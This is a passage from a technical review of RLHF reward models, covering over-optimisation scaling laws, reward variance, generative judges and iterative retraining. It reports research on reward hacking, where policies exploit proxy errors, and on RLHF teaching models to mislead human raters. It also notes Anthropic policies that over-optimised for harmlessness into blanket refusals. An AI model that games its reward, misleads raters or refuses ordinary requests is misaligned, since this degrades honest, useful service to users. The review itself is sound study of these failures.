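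Both routes learn from a limited set of comparisons, which can't determine how good every unfamiliar answer is. The similar curves show that over-optimisation still occurs without a reward model, though they don't prove that the limited data does equal harm in both routes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a known weakness of DPO and proposes a more cautious method that uses an ensemble.

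### How much optimisation the data can support

If limited data are the common cause, the safe amount of optimisation should depend on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues could not describe this relationship cleanly, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked it out in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may move from the reference.

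Their model treats answers as random draws. Each possible answer has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. However the developer uses the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof establishes two limits separately, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the cap on KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising the average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so the average can rise by at most 2σ with 2 nats and 4σ with 8 nats.

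The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of those answers is the average. Even if a policy ranked the answers it has data on perfectly, it could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as σ√(2 log N).

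Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case where the gain comes close to the upper limit. They chose about √(2M) answers and compared every pair, which is enough to rank them all. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the result.

The practical advice is to let K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. The theorem describes the best possible use of the data, for which the gain levels off as K increases, so it doesn't predict the downward part of Gao's curves.

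#### The experiment and the value of ten times more data

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

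With noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward between data sizes. For the smallest proxy, its R² was 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a line in log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The results for that proxy can't distinguish √log M from log M, but the larger proxies gave stronger evidence for √log M. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the line in √log M still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

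Ignoring constants and taking p as 1, the formula implies these returns to more data:

| Comparisons (M) | √log M | Increase from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |

Doubling the gain would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The percentages are larger if few answers are relevant to each prompt. With p = 0.001, going from 100,000 to 1 million comparisons raises the upper limit by 20%. Ten times as much data also justifies a KL budget 2.3 nats (log 10) larger. In best-of-n, that means about ten times as many samples.

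The experiment added data by adding prompts, so it doesn't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They used best-of-n and, separately, reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential of the proxy's score, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Their theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that update the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest answers.

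### Bounds under reward shift

The bound by Tang and colleagues starts from the reward model's typical error instead of the number of comparisons, and multiplies that error by an amplification factor. For best-of-n, if no two answers have the same score, the factor is n/√(2n − 1), or roughly √(n/2). The factor is 2.3 for 10 samples and 22 for 1,000.

The worst-case damage therefore grows much faster than the damage Gao and colleagues measured. Going from 10 to 1,000 samples roughly doubles d but raises the amplification factor almost tenfold. The bound covers the worst case, so it can't predict where the gold reward will peak.

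A change in prompts adds to the problem. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the preference data but 50% of the prompts the policy receives. This mismatch alone has an amplification factor of 1.67. Tang and colleagues proved that the total amplification factor is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers, which is 37 with 1,000 samples.

Their full result, from February 2026, bounds the difference between the objective a developer measures and the true one. The bound includes reward shift, sampling error and an error from clipping extreme log-ratios in the KL penalty. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, with 10,000 prompts and one answer to each, the sampling error is at most about 0.03 with 95% confidence, before an adjustment for the penalty. Reward shift could add 0.5 if the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and the amplification factor is 5. Testing on more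 prompts reduces only the sampling error, but preference data closer to the policy's own answers can reduce the reward shift.

### What a gold model cannot show about human judgement

In these simulations the gold model is right by definition, so the results don't show its mistakes. For example, Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would call the second answer worse, but it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

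The rise and fall also occurs when real people judge the policy's outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the summaries with reference summaries. As optimisation increased, people's preference for the policies' summaries rose, then fell, and eventually became negatively correlated with the reward model's predictions. This confirms the shape of the curve, but not Gao's formulas or coefficients.

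Human labels are also less consistent than a gold model's. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed only 67% of the time, whereas Gao's gold model always gave the same label to the same pair. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) showed that this can affect overoptimisation. It trained policies from LLaMA 7B with three kinds of feedback: human labels, labels from a varied group of simulated annotators with random noise, and labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Overoptimisation appeared with the human labels and the noisy simulation but not with the single GPT-4 judge. With that judge, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but with human labels and human evaluation, PPO won 55% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

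The single GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters at least as well as another person did, but its labels varied much less. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation can occur without label noise, but a simulation with perfectly consistent labels may underestimate how soon it starts.

The choice of gold model affects the results too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture. But a large gold model may still share errors with the proxies, especially if they come from the same family, as they do in Gao's experiment. The policy can exploit a shared error without lowering its gold reward.

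People can also make systematic mistakes, such as approving a wrong answer because it is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made this worse. In a reading-comprehension task with a general reward model, human approval of the policy's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In a programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points.

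This evidence is weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and the policy saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated the training with a general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and other corrections, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would have approved more wrong answers from the corrected policy.

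## Accurate reward models that train policies slowly

Errors in the reward model cause overoptimisation, but removing them does not ensure fast training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that a policy can improve extremely slowly even when the reward model puts every pair of answers in the right order.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how many pairs it orders correctly, so a correct pair with a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 5. The size of the gap matters in policy training because each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the baseline. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, their rewards are all close to the baseline and the updates barely change the policy.

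Reward variance measures this spread. For one prompt, it is the average squared difference between the score of an answer sampled from the policy and the policy's average score on that prompt. Only answers that the policy writes contribute much, so reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy.

Lambert and Calandra had already described the general problem in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), where they called it objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor overall isn't always the most useful one for the task. In RLHF, developers assume that improvements in reward model training, policy training and the final evaluation go together. Lambert and Calandra made their argument without experiments, and they were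 mainly concerned that scores could rise without the policy getting better. Low reward variance causes a different mismatch, in which the scores are accurate but the policy hardly changes.

### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
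|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.00027 |
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 0.116 |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number per answer. If it follows the exact gradient and all answers start out equally likely, each answer's probability initially changes in proportion to its score minus the average score. For A this difference is 0.02 with the narrow model and 0.467 with the wide one, so A gains probability 23 times as fast with the wide model. The wide model also wrongly scores C above B, which offsets some of the gain, but the true reward still rises 15 times as fast.

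In this setting, the true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between the scores and the true rewards, which is their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The wide model's correlation is only 0.72, against 1 for the narrow model, but its scores are spread 21 times as widely, which gives the figure of 15 (0.72 × 21).

Without a KL penalty, training with either reward model would eventually produce a policy that always writes A, though it would take longer with the narrow model. With a penalty, the narrow model also limits how often even the ideal policy writes A. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the ideal policy writes A only 47% of the time under the narrow model, compared with almost always under the wide model.

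Under best-of-n, the narrow model does better instead, because only the order of the scores matters. It always picks the best answer in the sample, while the wide model picks C over B whenever A is missing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one under best-of-n.

### A lower limit on training time

The main theorem covers policies that write one token at a time, as language models do. If v is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then

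time to raise the average reward by a given amount ≥ constant × v^(−1/3).

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. In the example, the wide model's variance is 433 times the narrow model's, so the limit is 7.6 times higher for the narrow model. For the simpler policy with one number per answer, the variance is raised to the power −1/2 in the proof, so the limit is 21 times higher.

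Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when reward variance is low. This did not prove that training is slow, because a small gradient could grow quickly after the first few steps. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

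A second theorem, for the simpler kind of policy, compares two extreme reward models. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given improvement takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the policy quickly, provided the KL penalty is small. The inaccurate model scores one very good answer far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy only has to learn to give the one good answer, which takes less time the more often it already gives it.

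Nobody would build either reward model. The theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, but it doesn't imply that inaccuracy helps.

### How far normalisation helps

Developers can fix this problem in the example by rescaling the scores. Dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation gives both reward models a variance of 1. Training on the narrow model then raises the true reward 1.4 times as fast as training on the other, because its ranking is better. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, rescales rewards this way. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

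*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* normalised each reward model's scores by a single standard deviation, computed over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This puts different reward models on a common scale but doesn't help a model whose scores vary mainly from prompt to prompt. If every answer to an easy prompt scores about 3 and every answer to a hard one about −3, the overall spread is large, but the policy can't learn from that spread because it doesn't choose the prompts. After this normalisation, reward variance is roughly the share of the total variation in scores that lies between answers to the same prompt.

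Dividing rewards prompt by prompt has a drawback too, because it enlarges the reward model's random errors along with the real differences between answers. If the real differences are about 0.02 and the errors are about 0.05, the policy gets full-sized updates that consist mostly of noise. In preliminary experiments, multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change the paper's findings.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help a policy learn when they are all identical. An answer key for mathematics problems is perfectly accurate, but when a policy samples eight answers and all are wrong, each gets a score of 0. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all wrong.

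### Less accurate reward models that trained faster

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts each, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, from 0% to 100%. The other prompts kept UltraFeedback's answers from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two versions of the gold reward.

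| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

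The policy was trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It wrote two answers to each prompt, and the reward of each answer was the baseline for the other. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training on the shrunken gold reward raised the policy's gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, even training directly on the ordinary gold reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned reward models.

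The advantage was temporary because, with the trained reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached the same gold reward with less KL divergence. A slow but accurate reward model can therefore be the better choice for a developer who has plenty of compute and wants the policy to stay close to its starting point.

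Reward variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training better than the rise in the gold reward. Across the five trained reward models and the shrunken gold reward, its correlations with these two gains after the first stage of training were 0.98 and 0.83. The researchers repeated the experiment three times, with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data or another gold reward. In these repeats, variance had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in the training reward, but only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in the gold reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold gain better, with correlations of 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 in the others. That fits the covariance calculation, where a wide spread of scores helps only to the extent that it follows the true reward. All these correlations are rough because each experiment used only six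 reward models.

The shrunken gold reward is also an artificial case. GRPO would have undone the shrinking almost completely, and the researchers didn't test this reward model with GRPO. The comparison among the trained reward models is more realistic evidence, because their low variance came from their training data.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and every other answer −1. If the policy writes the excellent answer with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). A policy that writes it half the time has a variance of 1 and learns quickly, while one that writes it once in a million attempts has a variance of 0.000004 and learns very slowly. A second reward model that singles out a different excellent answer could suit the second policy and be useless for the first, even if both policies start with the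 same average true reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* looked for this effect with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench and the average increase in gold reward across three short RLOO runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
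| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score produced the largest gain in gold reward for only one of the three policies. For Llama-3.2-1B, the largest gain came from a reward model that scored 16 points lower on the benchmark. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all three policies and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it ranked the policies' answers least accurately and never produced the largest gain in gold reward.

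The effect was weaker with larger policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though for one of them the differences were within the variation between runs. With GRPO instead of RLOO, the four reward models gave Llama-3.2-1B nearly equal gains, from 0.274 to 0.290. A developer can't rely on a benchmark to choose between reward models with similar scores, but these results don't show that benchmark scores are useless.

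### Turning a verdict into a reward

Generative reward models have a related problem, because they naturally output a comparison in words. The model reads an instruction, a prompt and two answers labelled A and B, and predicts the token that names the better answer. Training minimises −log P(correct label), the usual next-token loss. Many such models first write an analysis of both answers, which lets them use reasoning abilities that an explicit reward model doesn't use to produce its single output.

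Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each answer. Usually, a judge compares each sampled answer with a reference answer, which the current policy generates by choosing the most probable token at every step. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to a verdict in favour of the sampled answer.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that much of a reward model's skill at ranking answers doesn't carry over to the policy trained on it. They trained explicit and generative reward models on the same 40,500 labelled comparisons. The generative models were much better at ranking answers on two benchmarks, but policies trained on their probabilities were only slightly better. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the generative model won 31.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the policy trained with the explicit one won 30.5%. The test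 has 805 prompts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The generative models' ranking advantage may not be due to their format alone, because they also learned from explanations written by human annotators, which the explicit models never saw.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the judge's probabilities. Once the judge has written an analysis that favours one answer, the probability of its verdict is nearly 0 or 1. If five of eight answers beat the reference, all five may get a reward of about 0.99, so the policy can't learn which of them is best. The probability also reflects how confident the judge is, which isn't the same as how much better an answer is.

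#### Counting wins instead of reading probabilities

Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses only the judge's verdicts. In one version, the judge compares the policy's eight answers with each other, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. In the other, the judge compares each answer with eight "anchor" answers from a fixed reference policy, and the answer is again rewarded for its wins. The anchors stay fixed because anchors from the current policy would improve during training, and the same answer would then earn less and less.

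The judge's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote makes cycles less likely. To resolve any remaining cycles, Wang and colleagues look for the overall ranking that overrules the fewest votes.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B that reason before answering.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
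|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Explicit reward model | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Generative, wins against each other | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Generative, wins against anchors, eight votes each | 37.5% | 41.3% |

Higher reward variance can't explain these gains, because the policies were trained with GRPO, which already cancels the scale of the rewards, so the order or spacing of the rewards must have improved. Some of the improvement may also come from querying the judge more often. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 comparisons and comparing each with eight anchors takes 64, while the probability method needs only eight. The experiments didn't include a version of the probability method with as many comparisons.

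Win counts also don't show how much better one answer is than another. A consistent ranking of eight answers always produces 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, however much the answers differ in quality. The policy therefore gets a full-sized update even when all eight are equally good. Anchors should reduce this problem, because equally good answers tend to beat the same anchors.

### Comparing each answer with a good anchor

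Probabilities can work better as rewards when the judge gives its verdict without writing an analysis first. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a judge on about 262,000 human comparisons to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. Their method, Pairwise-RL, runs the judge on the policy's answer and an anchor answer in both orders, then averages the two probabilities that the policy's answer is better. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.7. Two identical answers get exactly 0.5, even if the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

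The judge was more accurate than an explicit reward model on familiar data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% against 70.9%). When Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests with Pairwise-RL and 50.9 with standard PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, with a gain of 3 points on the science test GPQA and a loss of 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. The network that estimates the baseline also received the anchor as input, so the reward wasn't the only change.

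The choice of anchor affects how much the rewards differ. If the judge's probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers that score 0 and 1 points above the anchor get rewards of 0.50 and 0.73. With an anchor 4 points worse, the same answers get 0.98 and 0.99, and the policy learns little from the difference. This slows training, but Xu and colleagues see an advantage in it, because the policy stops optimising for reward on prompts where it already does well. That should limit overoptimisation, and so can protect the policy from the reward model's errors.

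They tested anchors of different quality on a smaller model. The fine-tuned policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and an explicit reward model chose one as the anchor. The trained policy's overall score was 39.2 with a single random answer as the anchor, 40.7 with the best of 5 and 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. They suggest that the explicit reward model's choices became unreliable when it selected from so many answers. Using the worst of 5 as the anchor also beat using a random answer, scoring 40.1. They attribute this to the quality of a random answer varying more from prompt to prompt, which makes the meaning of a given reward vary more too.

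POLAR (2025) also scores answers against a reference, but most of its training needs no human labels. It first trains a reward model to tell policies apart, by giving a higher score to a pair of answers from the same language model than to a pair from different models. The labels come from recording which model wrote each answer. POLAR then fine-tunes the reward model on human rankings. During policy training, the reward model scores how closely the policy's answer matches the behaviour in a reference answer, so someone still has to supply good references.

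### Better probabilities without a clearly better policy

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* found that a judge's rewards stayed close to a small policy's true accuracy in mathematics. It also tested whether more accurate probabilities help the policy. Without writing any text, the judge gives a probability that an answer is correct. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They compared this judge with an ordinary one built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, which used next-token probabilities and had the same adjustments.

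Both judges scored the 25,600 answers from each run. The new judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, after grouping answers with similar predictions. The new judge also ranked answers slightly better. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

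Halving the judge's calibration error made no clear difference to the policy. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test set rose from 72.2% to 76.8% after training with the better-calibrated judge, 75.5% with the ordinary judge and 76.9% with the answer key. The difference between the judges was within the uncertainty of a single run. One likely reason is that more than half of the groups contained only right or only wrong answers, and in those groups the policy can't learn much about correctness from better probabilities.

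In a second experiment, on problems the starting policy usually failed, a small gap between the rewards for good and bad answers slowed training. The reward combined the judge's probability with partial credit for correct steps. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, so the smaller gap led to smaller updates. Near the end of training, the policy solved 19.6% of its training problems, compared with 23.0% when trained with the answer key. The judge's errors also contributed to this difference, since it recognised only 65% of the correct answers.

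Adding reward variance where the answer key gives none had little effect. When the researchers kept the answer key but gave failed answers partial credit for correct steps, the policy scored 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference well within the noise. Each result comes from one run with a small policy, and the company that built the judge carried out the study.

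### Testing a reward model on the policy it will train

A reward-model test should use answers from the policy the developer intends to train. The developer can sample several answers to each training prompt, score them, and normalise the scores exactly as the training program will. The reward variance for each prompt then shows where the policy has something to learn from. This needs no human labels, so it is easy to do for every candidate reward model. The average variance can hide prompts with almost none, as with the gold reward that was shrunk on only half of the prompts, so the share of such prompts is also worth reporting.

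A developer who looked only at variance would favour a reward model like RM-Gemma-2B, whose scores differed widely but often in the wrong direction. So the developer also needs trusted ratings of the same answers for a sample of prompts. If training keeps the scale of the rewards, as RLOO does, the covariance between scores and ratings within each prompt is most relevant. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, the correlation is more relevant. For best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters.

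The results apply to the policy at the time of the test. As the policy learns to write good answers to a prompt nearly every time, the variance on that prompt shrinks. Unlike accuracy, the variance is easy to recompute at every checkpoint because it requires no new ratings.

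## Reward models retrained during real training: game agents, Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2 and GPT-4o

Developers need new human ratings to check a reward model's accuracy on a policy's latest answers, and they can also use those ratings to retrain the reward model. Researchers did this before RLHF was used for chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of short video clips. They also tested the effect of stopping the comparisons early.

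### Preferences collected only at the start

Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy played and learned to earn more predicted reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and judged which was better. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The policy then used the updated reward model as it continued to play.

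The rate of requests for comparisons fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps played. Each doubling of training therefore received the same number of labels, with as many between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. This gave the policy a usable reward model early on and still left labels for situations it reached only later.

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead. The agents did poorly, most clearly in Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth and each scores when the other misses. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence indefinitely.

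Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can produce strange behaviour. In Pong, an untrained player misses constantly and rarely scores, so the reward model probably learned from early clips to penalise misses but had little evidence about winning points. It would then give an endless volley a very high reward.

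In this experiment, a program labelled the clips using the game's real score, so mistakes by human raters can't explain the failure. The labels were correct but covered too few situations. The effect may be milder for a language model that already writes fluently, because it changes less during RLHF than an agent that starts with random play.

Collecting labels throughout training doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In the main Atari experiments, human labels often worked slightly worse than the same number of synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people labelled at an uneven rate, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

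### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the *more harmful* one.

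#### Why high scores were less reliable

A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Anthropic's reward models trained on helpfulness data were well calibrated on ordinary pairs, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Accuracy fell, however, when both answers had high scores.

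Bai and colleagues give three reasons why accuracy is lower among good answers. These answers may differ in ways that are harder to recognise, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated. If one answer leads by 0.2, such a model predicts that people will choose it only 55% of the time. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but a shortage of training data does make errors more likely.

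To look for such errors without collecting new labels, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher average score. The policy had begun to exploit errors that the second model didn't share. This happened later with larger reward models, as Gao and colleagues also found.

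This test can miss errors that both reward models share, because both halves of the data contained answers from the same language models. In the earlier example with four answers, D would have been rare in both halves, so both reward models might have overrated it. A gap between the two scores is evidence of overoptimisation, but finding none is only weak evidence that the policy is still improving. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the test inconclusive.

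#### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of training, the reward model's score rose almost in a straight line with √KL. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size ε in the policy. KL divergence grows as ε², while the average reward can rise in proportion to ε because nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for reward. The gain in reward is then proportional to √KL. If the policy has gained 1 point by 4 nats, it should have gained 2 points in total by 16 nats and 3 by 36.

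They also speculated that a line of this kind might be an upper limit on the reward. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the analysis by Aouad and colleagues implies such a limit, with a gain of at most σ√(2 × KL).

The straight line describes the reward model's score, not people's opinion of the answers. To measure that opinion, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved considerably, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions. Distribution shift accounted for a significant part of the discrepancy. The KL penalty could have done little to prevent it, because its coefficient was 0.001, so a KL divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.1 points.

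#### Fresh comparisons from better policies

To address this, Anthropic collected more comparisons of high-scoring answers, which had been scarce. A policy trained for high scores produces many such answers, so the researchers gave their best policy to the crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

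The table shows the three resulting groups of comparisons. The last column gives the final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each group. That model had trained on all three groups.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n from that model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
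| RLHF policies, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The final reward model scored the new answers higher than the earlier ones, and the new answers filled the upper end of the range. But it ranked the new answers less accurately than the earlier ones, even after training on comparisons of this kind. Better policies produce pairs that are harder to tell apart, so retraining can improve the reward model without restoring its original accuracy.

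Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly loop to policies trained only on the first two groups. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One policy's reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons from the first group, and the other's trained on about 15,000 from each of the three groups. The total amount of data and the settings were the same, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had trained on all three groups.

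This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, not only their number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The policy-training prompts also differed, since each run took some from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also caution that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which complicates their online results.

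#### A gap the loop left open

The weekly updates added no red-teaming comparisons, although Anthropic had already seen policies over-optimise for harmlessness. Earlier policies had given the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it.

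Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to their data collection, in which crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer at each turn and the conversation continued from there. The comparisons therefore gave the reward model many bad answers but few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains what is wrong with it. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. Using more helpfulness prompts in policy training partly solved the problem. To solve it fully, the researchers planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best answer in these conversations too.

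### Llama 2 and its five versions

Meta used a similar loop on a larger scale for its open-weight chat model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting more than 1 million human comparisons in weekly batches. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict, and a single model would have had to learn both.

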